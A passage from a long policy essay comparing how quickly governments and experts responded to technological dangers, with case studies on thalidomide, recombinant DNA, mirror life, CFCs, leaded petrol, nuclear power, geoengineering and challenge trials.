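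John Kingdon's theory of policy windows helps explain the gap. Kingdon, an American political scientist, held 247 interviews about health and transport policy between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the federal government. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and that major change happens when somebody joins them during a short period of opportunity. A disaster can supply the problem but not an already drafted bill. Observers usually identify a window after a law has passed, so the theory explains past reforms better than it predicts new ones.

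In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described why periods of public alarm end. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it, until an event causes alarm and a burst of confidence that the problem can be solved. People gradually realise what they would have to give up for a solution, and their interest fades. Downs thought the agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm often survive it, so even a short one can have lasting effects if it produces an institution. He reasoned from examples rather than a systematic sample. He expected environmental issues to hold attention longer than most.

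The number of deaths a danger causes is a poor guide to how much it alarms people. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon put nuclear power first, and a group of experts put it twentieth. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths fairly closely. The other respondents knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they also considered whether a hazard was new, invisible or poorly understood, and whether it was dreaded, meaning uncontrollable, involuntary and capable of killing many people at once. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

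On both of Slovic's scales, a technology that might cause a global catastrophe should alarm people more than its death toll so far would suggest. This supports Schubert's view that forecasters underestimate the response, although the surveys measured what people felt and wanted, and governments do not always act on that. Technology and Society notes that warnings have tended to work when they were vivid and urgent, described a danger that crosses borders, and came from people with special knowledge, often the people who built the technology. But there have been so many warnings since 1945 that people risk becoming numb to them.

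### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained that people can change a technology cheaply early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories, customers have changed their habits, and changing the technology is slow and expensive. A society that acts early must therefore act before experts can agree. If it waits, the response lag grows because choosing a measure and putting it into effect take much longer.

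Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended keeping technologies easy to correct by choosing designs that people can abandon with little loss and by actively looking for signs of error. This is sensible for most products, but it assumes that someone will still be able to correct errors after the first serious one.

The two problems in the dilemma also have different causes. A technology becomes more entrenched the more useful it is and the more people invest in it, but how long its harm stays hidden depends on the biology or physics. A harmful drug is easy to withdraw if doctors have alternatives, but somebody has to identify the harm first, which took years with thalidomide.

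### Visible harm: thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries soon recommended it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* records that the makers advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. More than 10,000 babies were born with defects, many with shortened or missing limbs. That is an average of about 200 a month over the four years of sale, and probably far more towards the end.

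German journals reported nerve damage in long-term users of thalidomide in 1960, and the British doctor Leslie Florence described similar symptoms in a short letter to the *British Medical Journal*. Neither finding showed that the drug could harm a foetus. When doctors noticed the malformed babies, they considered genetics, pollution and nuclear radiation, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents and their doctors. About 20 per cent of the mothers at first reported taking thalidomide, but half did when he asked about it by name, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. On 15 November 1961 Lenz told the company that he suspected the drug, and five days later he told a medical meeting. By the following March, many countries had banned it.

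Part of the delay was unavoidable, because thalidomide does its damage around the sixth and seventh weeks of pregnancy and the baby is born nearly eight months later. Even if a doctor had recognised the first case at birth, other women would have been taking the drug throughout those months.

The United States largely escaped the harm from thalidomide because it already had an official who could block the drug's sale. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had seen the German reports of side effects and asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. But her power was limited. Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago* that a company could sell a new drug sixty days after filing its application unless the agency objected, and could meanwhile send samples to doctors to try on patients. The American distributor had sent out more than 2.5 million tablets, which reached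 about 20,000 people. The FDA linked 17 cases of birth defects in the country to the drug.

The new American law is a clear example of a policy window. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years, and his bill was stalling when he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The law required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, to report side effects and to give the FDA a plan before testing a drug on people. Kennedy signed it eleven months after Lenz's warning and only three months after Kefauver went to the press.

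The law that passed was partly made up of proposals Kefauver already had ready. His price controls were dropped, but the requirement to prove effectiveness survived, even though nobody had disputed that thalidomide worked as a sedative. Average approvals of new single drugs fell from 46.2 a year to 15.7 a year in the following decade. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless ones that the law was meant to stop, so the drop doesn't show how much patients lost. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched animal testing, and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice. This criticism is too harsh on the law as a whole, because the requirements for proper trials and for reporting side effects did address what had gone wrong. But a government acting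 quickly after a disaster will tend to adopt whatever proposals are available, and these may address the danger only in part.

### Scientists' concern before any harm: recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

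In 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids published a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974, Berg and ten others asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976.

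The steps went quickly because the experts who had to agree were also the people who had to change their behaviour. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on the same kind of public funding, and no product was yet on sale. Berg wrote in 2008 that such a meeting would be harder to repeat once many of the scientists worked for companies. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar is not evidence of how military rivals might restrain themselves.

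Many biologists soon doubted that the precautions had been necessary. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to see it as a mistake and complained that the rules wasted time and money on an imaginary danger. Researchers who put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria found that the DNA infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and most of the work eventually needed no special permission.

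These results show that the danger was small, but they don't show that pausing was a bad decision in 1974, when nobody had done the experiments. The pause lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of research. The rules that followed were more burdensome, but they could be loosened as evidence arrived, much as Collingridge recommended. On the question of sleepwalking, Asilomar is evidence that experts can respond before anyone is hurt, though there was probably no disaster to avert. Scientists also only had to delay work they expected to resume, which is much easier than giving it up.

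### A warning about something nobody has built: mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. None exists, and evolution cannot produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually make one.

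In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that scientists should not create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply in people, animals and plants without facing normal immune defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, which are common enough in nature. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They judged that countermeasures could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, and that the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away.

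In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, James Smith (2025) traced the basic idea to a 1992 letter in *Science*. The letter said that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone hoping to make it should consider this first. For a long time, though, some scientists took the same fact as a reason to think mirror life would be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror organisms as a safely contained system because they would not interact with the rest of life. Church later signed the 2024 warning. Most of his co-signatories had also doubted the danger at first, and several had worked towards making mirror organisms, which gave the warning unusual credibility.

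It is debatable whether the 1992 letter was a usable sign of danger. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that nobody thoroughly assessed the risk until building mirror life began to look possible. Scientists had little reason to spend years on a hazard that no laboratory could create, so it would be unfair to count all 32 years as delay.

Official reactions came quickly after the paper. The British government's science office held an expert meeting in January 2025, and Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board urged governments to establish international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.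 In July *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) listed the creation of mirror organisms among the experiments that federal money may not support.

The American ban has large gaps. According to a footnote to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require further legislation. The policy does not generally prohibit purely computational design work, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by organisers of a conference in Singapore in September 2026, notes that no binding global ban exists and that many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. However, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't think anybody is now actively trying to make a mirror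 bacterium.

Experts do not fully agree about the danger either. Speakers at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) differed on whether mirror cells could survive in nature, and said that significant evidence was missing. One thought it was too early to decide how to reduce the risk. More research may not settle all of this. Former members of an American biosecurity advisory board observe in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that informed people often disagree about dangerous experiments because weighing risks against benefits involves their values.

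The main policy dispute is over how long to wait. The organisers of a workshop described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* favour "evidence gates", scientific milestones agreed beforehand that would trigger a fresh assessment. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research institute RAND, that adapting as evidence arrives offers little protection. They say there are few reliable early signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Some forecasters make a similar argument about AI.

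In the model, the time available to act depends on which sign people wait for. It may be ten years or more from the 2024 paper, but could be close to zero from the first living mirror cell. Evidence gates could therefore work only if they come well before that cell exists. One candidate is a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Some scientists think nobody should build one. But participants at the National Academies disagreed about how many difficult steps would remain between a mirror ribosome and a self-copying organism, and nobody can place a gate confidently without knowing that.

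The time left to act may also be shrinking. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness from non-living chemicals, and it copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

Mirror life is an encouraging case, but an easy one in that there is little to gain from creating it. Adamala and colleagues found few benefits in making a mirror bacterium, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and nobody would get rich by making the first one. Competition would matter more if a government came to see them as a controllable weapon, which Kalra and colleagues consider possible. Restricting the research at an earlier stage would also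 mean giving up more, because more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid.

### Which dangers get a fast response

In all three cases, a major American measure came eleven months to two years after a prominent expert warning. The time before the warning varied far more.

| | Thalidomide | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early published sign | Nerve damage, 1960 | Scientists' letter, September 1973 | Letter in *Science*, 1992 |
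| Prominent expert warning | November 1961 | July 1974 | December 2024 |
| Major American measure | Drug law, October 1962 | NIH rules, June 1976 | Funding ban, July 2026 |
| Warning to measure | 11 months | 23 months | 19 months |

Three cases in which governments acted can't show how long governments usually take, and the Exxon Valdez spill ended a deadlock that had lasted fourteen years. The cases do suggest that how experts come to agree about a harm deserves more attention than forecasters usually give it. Experts agree sooner when a harm is distinctive and soon follows its cause. Doctors noticed a cluster of missing limbs because the defect was so rare, whereas a drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks could have gone unnoticed for decades. Agreement is slowest when nobody can observe the harm without causing it.

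Officials and the public notice a danger sooner when it is sudden and dreaded and has identifiable victims. A danger without victims needs respected advocates to get attention, and it helps if they are giving up something themselves, as several of the mirror life scientists did. Choosing a measure is quicker when a proposal already exists and few people would lose by it. It takes much longer when a profitable industry is involved or a rival might not comply.

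The last step depends on whether somebody controls something everyone needs, such as approval or funding. A drug regulator can keep a product off the market, and a dominant funder can redirect most laboratories' work within a year. But the regulator has much less power over a product already in millions of homes, and the funder has much less power over a laboratory that funds itself.

The window for action depends on different features of the danger, some of which also lengthen the lag. A harm that stays hidden for years delays agreement while the damage accumulates. An organism that copies itself may provide no usable evidence until it has escaped. Forecasts for such dangers will therefore tend to be too optimistic if they use average response times from ordinary hazards, unless people are willing to act on an argument before any harm is visible.

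## How rules, norms and substitutes changed civilian technologies

A society can act against a dangerous technology in time and still end up worse off, because what people use instead may do more harm. To judge a response, we need to compare the harm it prevented with the harm the replacement caused.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands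 of ozone molecules.

American shoppers began buying fewer aerosol cans before their government acted. One large manufacturer dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. CFCs were easy to replace in sprays because pumps and cheap propellants such as butane worked about as well. But demand for refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids for electronics kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production of CFCs was rising again. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986 because new rules seemed likely, so the threat of a treaty helped produce the substitutes that made one affordable.

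In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The lowest reading each year fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before measurements over Antarctica confirmed that chlorine was the cause. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries got ten more years and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund to pay for the change.

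The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. This reversed the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes, because a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) estimated what the controls achieved by simulating a "world avoided" in which ozone-depleting chemicals kept increasing by 3 per cent a year. In that world, 17 per cent of the ozone layer was gone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

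Like other baseline forecasts, this one leaves out how people would respond to the damage. After losing a sixth of their ozone by 2020, people would hardly have kept raising CFC production for another 45 years. The simulation compares the actual controls with a world that never adopts any, but without the 1987 treaty, countries would probably have agreed to one later. The delay would still have been harmful, because at 3 per cent annual growth production rises by a third in ten years, and the most common CFCs stay in the air for decades.

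Some experts also underestimated how well governments would cooperate. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it did, and called himself "pretty naive about the politics". One scientist's recollection is weak evidence of sleepwalk bias, though Schubert's argument depends on evidence of this kind.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, slightly later than that assessment. The large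 hole in 2026 followed one of the smallest since 1992, mostly because of differences in the weather. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica is a steadier measure of recovery. According to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), it has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole appeared.

The phase-out is nearly complete, but factories still use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials, and some of these leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks and debris from spacecraft could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) reports that governments postponed a decision on the raw materials in 2025. It also notes that aircraft still carry a banned type of fire suppressant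 because no alternative works well enough.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down too, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. CFCs were also strong greenhouse gases, so replacing them with HFCs was worthwhile even before the Kigali agreement. Funding for the next stage is lower. According to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), governments approved $695 million for the Multilateral Fund in November 2026. The previous three-year figure was $965 million, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites a campaign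 group's estimate that the fund needs at least $1.23 billion.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who introduced CFCs as refrigerants, had earlier discovered that tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and DuPont manufactured it. Everybody involved knew lead was poisonous. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but refiners needed much more of it, and nobody could patent it.

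In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some of them after violent hallucinations. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales the following spring while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee, which had about seven months, compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not. It found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The response to this warning event was fast, but the deaths had drawn attention to the wrong harm. A study that short could detect acute poisoning but not the effects on a child of breathing small amounts of lead for years.

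The committee also asked for further research at public expense, but the government never funded it, so the industry did. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont, and for about forty years he was the leading authority on the subject. He held that the body deals safely with lead below a certain level and that critics had to prove otherwise, which few had the money to try. Nearly all of the response lag came in the first step, because the companies that would lose from an agreement among experts were paying for most of the research.

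In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed.

The scientific agreement began to break down in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The American phase-out began the following decade, but largely because of smog. Most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to meet new limits on other exhaust gases. Lead ruins these converters, so the government ordered large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded fuel for its cars. The government issued a separate rule to protect health, and Ethyl challenged it in court but lost in 1976. Refiners could replace the lead for a cent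 or two a gallon.

A national health survey was under way while lead was being removed from petrol. It showed that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the amount of lead in petrol. This persuaded many officials that petrol was a major source, and in 1985 the government ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent. Other countries followed over several decades. Algeria was the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning. Many small aircraft still use it.

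In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that about 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children, and that lead had reduced the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. A large part of that loss came from leaded petrol, which refiners could have replaced cheaply. Paint and pipes also contributed, so a ban on leaded petrol in 1926 would not have prevented all of it.

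### Nuclear power

The public responded early and strongly to nuclear power, but it is doubtful that this response reduced total harm. Nuclear power is one of three cases investigated in the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The project defines a resisted technological temptation as a case in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The other two cases are solar geoengineering and human challenge trials.

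AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces American opposition to nuclear power back to a proposed plant at Bodega Bay, California, which its developers abandoned in 1964 after local protests. Similar campaigns grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes when plants were already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Construction has started on very few American reactors since 1978, and the two that were completed, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. AI Impacts leaves open whether activists intended to make nuclear power too expensive to compete or whether regulators had no reason to care about cost.

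High costs can perpetuate themselves. Most technologies get cheaper as people build more of them, and engineers describe this with a learning rate, LR, the fraction by which the cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. After n doublings,

cost = first cost × (1 − LR)ⁿ.

In 2017 the Australian researcher Peter Lang estimated that the cost of American reactors fell by 23 per cent with each doubling of capacity until the late 1960s, then rose by about 94 per cent with each doubling. He calculated that if the early rates of cost reduction and construction had continued worldwide, nuclear power would now cost about a tenth of what it does and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths from burning coal and gas.

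Those figures are better as an upper limit than as an estimate. The early cost trend is unreliable because there were few reactors and manufacturers sold some at a loss to win customers. No technology is certain to keep its early learning rate for fifty years. Orders also slowed in the 1970s because interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew less than utilities had expected. A 2020 study led by MIT researchers found that 72 per cent of the rise in American plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules, poor management and low productivity all added to these expenses. Costs also rose somewhat in France, where the rules changed less and one company built a series of similar reactors.

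South Korea is the best evidence that rising nuclear construction costs were avoidable. AI Impacts reports that costs there did not increase after 1970 as they did elsewhere, and that they are about a quarter of American costs. Regulation and opposition therefore probably explain much of the increase in American costs, though nobody can say exactly how much.

This complicates Barnett and colleagues' point about cheap substitutes for nuclear power. Coal and gas cost about the same as nuclear partly because Americans stopped building reactors and so stopped learning how to build them cheaply. Restricting a technology early can make its substitutes look better for decades.

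France and Italy went in opposite directions on nuclear power, and the price of substitutes does not explain why. Both had little oil or gas of their own when the 1973 oil crisis began. The French government announced a huge nuclear programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and France now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to restart nuclear power, 94 per cent of those voting in a 2011 referendum rejected the plan, three months after the Fukushima accident. French protesters had no comparable way to stop their country's programme.

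To find out whether restraint reduced total harm, we can compare the deaths from each source of electricity. AI Impacts uses estimates of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, 3 for gas and 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Producing it would cause roughly

- 800 × 0.03 ≈ 24 deaths from nuclear power,
- 800 × 3 = 2,400 deaths from gas,
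- 800 × 25 = 20,000 deaths from coal.

The coal figure is probably too high for modern American plants with good filters, and strict safety rules may be one reason the nuclear figure is so low. But correcting for both would not close the gap. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl run from about 4,000 to 60,000. To match 20,000 deaths a year from coal, an American nuclear industry with looser rules would have needed five Chernobyls a year at the low estimate, or one every three years at the high estimate. Most of the deaths in the nuclear figure came from the evacuation in response to the Fukushima accident, not from radiation.

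The effects of Germany's nuclear phase-out have been measured more directly. Germany decided to close all its reactors after Fukushima and shut the last in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the early closures, which removed about half of the country's nuclear capacity. They estimated that replacing this electricity cost $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They put the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion. Opponents of nuclear power could fairly reply that these estimates give little weight to nuclear weapons proliferation, although that is a stronger argument against selling reactors abroad than against running them in Germany.

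The answer would be different if renewable energy had replaced the reactors. It increasingly can today, but in the 1970s and 1980s it could not, and utilities mostly burned coal instead.

Opinion has recently turned in favor of nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and the Italian government approved a bill that would allow reactors again. In the United States, the main new argument for nuclear power is that AI needs electricity. C3 News Magazine reports that Constellation Energy will reopen the Three Mile Island reactor that did not melt down and sell all its electricity to Microsoft. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says American support for nuclear power is at a record high, but warns that it will fade if projects keep running late and over budget.

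Much of the remaining opposition is about cost. A critic in Utility Dive argues that only federal subsidies saved most existing American reactors from closure and that renewables add as much capacity in two days as nuclear power adds in a year. Comparing capacity exaggerates the gap, because reactors run most of the time and solar panels do not, but even after adjusting for this, renewables would match a year of nuclear additions in about a week. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won’t Save the AI Buildout* points to missing fuel supplies and the lack of a permanent storage site for waste. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the government is using a supposed AI race with China to justify weaker safety standards. So far the nuclear revival consists more of reopened plants and signed agreements than of new reactors, and fifty years of lost construction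 experience will be expensive to recover, so the revival does not yet prove the determinist view that restraint only delays a useful technology.

### Solar geoengineering and human challenge trials

Scientists and ethics committees can hold a technology back before there is an industry to regulate. Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting a little sunlight, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. No government has tried it, although AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion.

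For decades most climate scientists avoided geoengineering, partly because they feared that a quick fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Few people enforced this norm, so a small group was able to relax it. In 2006 the journal *Climatic Change* published an essay calling for research by Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo, and says that the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

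Outdoor experiments remained much harder. In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles, but called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. AI Impacts notes that opponents say nobody has shown the method to be safe, while their opposition prevents the experiments that might show it. The same mechanism kept reactors expensive, but here it acts at an earlier stage. AI Impacts goes too far, however, in saying that opponents have effectively prevented research, because they have stopped most field tests but not computer modelling. Bednarz (2026), for example, used several climate models to project how the particles would affect ozone over this century.

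The concern about safety is reasonable. ScienceAlert describes simulations from the 2022 ozone assessment in which twenty years of spraying cooled the planet by 0.5 °C but reduced October ozone over Antarctica to its 1990 level, about a third of the natural amount. The climate benefits could still outweigh that harm, but a calculation that ignores side effects will exaggerate the value society has given up. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due in full at the end of the year, covers the question again. SilverLining's *Regulating the Sky* summarises a proposal to govern the particles under the ozone treaties.

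Restraint on solar geoengineering has weakened in some places and become law in others. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research, including small outdoor experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million that year to develop particles that it hopes to sell to governments. Florida made geoengineering a crime the same year. According to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), the Scottish government said in 2026 that it knew of no planned projects and that any proposal would need strict permits and full public consultation.

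In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. In an ordinary trial, they have to wait until enough participants catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts thinks that challenge trials might have brought the Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first Covid challenge study began in Britain in 2021, after regulators had already approved several vaccines. Eighteen of its young volunteers became infected, and none became seriously ill.

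Review boards have to approve medical experiments on people. The United States made them a general requirement in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts argues that a board takes the blame if it approves a trial that goes wrong, but gets little credit for a success and no blame for blocking something useful. Suppose a trial has a 1 per cent chance of killing one volunteer and a 20 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people by speeding up a vaccine. On average, it would save 2,000 lives and lose 0.01. A board member may still vote no, because they would be blamed for the volunteer's death but not for the deaths the vaccine could have prevented.

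It is less clear that review boards caused many deaths during the pandemic. Before researchers could infect volunteers, they had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose, which took months. Covid was also so common in 2020 that ordinary trials got results quickly, and they provided safety data on tens of thousands of people, including old people, whom nobody would deliberately infect. Limited manufacturing would also have reduced the benefit of earlier approval.

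AI Impacts raises a more basic doubt about both cases, and partly about nuclear power. A large benefit to society tempts only those who can capture it. A country that cooled the planet would pay the full cost and share the benefit with everyone, and Pfizer might have sold about as many vaccines had it started two months later. AI Impacts therefore cannot say whether the real temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The figure of trillions of dollars for geoengineering in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is also for the middle of this century, and a government can wait until then because the particles would take effect within months or years.

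These cases therefore do little to challenge Dafoe's theory. They show that norms can stop something valuable to the public when no single actor stands to gain much from breaking those norms.

### What made the difference

| | Cost of substitutes | Who controlled the technology | Visibility of harm | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Low, once companies looked for them | A few chemical companies | Invisible until the ozone hole | Scientists, consumers, then governments |
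| Leaded petrol | A cent or two a gallon | One seller and its owners | Slow, and spread over everybody | Weak from 1926 to the 1960s |
| Nuclear power | Similar price, far more air pollution | Utilities and governments | Rare, dramatic accidents | Strong locally, then nationally |
| Solar geoengineering | Waiting is cheap for now | No industry until recently | None yet | Scientists and small campaign groups |
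| Challenge trials | Slower trials | Drug companies and review boards | An injured volunteer is visible, deaths from delay are not | Professional ethics |

Cheap substitutes helped in every case, but they cannot explain the timing of the restrictions. Refiners could have replaced lead at little cost long before they did, and the aerosol bans began before there were good substitutes for CFCs in refrigerators. Having few producers made CFCs easier to regulate, because governments had only a few companies to deal with, but it made lead harder to regulate, because a few companies could control the research. DuPont made both products. It accepted limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacements, whereas Ethyl had no replacement for lead to sell. General Motors also turned against lead once it had sold its share of Ethyl and needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters. For any dangerous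 product, I would therefore ask which large company would profit from its removal.

People did much more about visible dangers, but how visible a danger was had little to do with how many lives were at stake. Germany closed reactors because of the Fukushima accident. Air pollution killed far more people every year, but coal plants closed much more slowly. Someone in 1965 who predicted that the public would turn against nuclear power would have been right, but wrong to expect fewer deaths as a result.

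All these measures also helped even when they only partly succeeded. If half the world's drivers switch to unleaded petrol, the air contains roughly half as much lead, and the Montreal Protocol could start by halving CFCs and tighten later. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount in use. Italy kept whatever safety it had gained at home by closing its reactors, even though France kept its own. But if one user of a technology could cause a global disaster, a ban in every country but one might achieve very little.

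## Restraint in weapons among rival states

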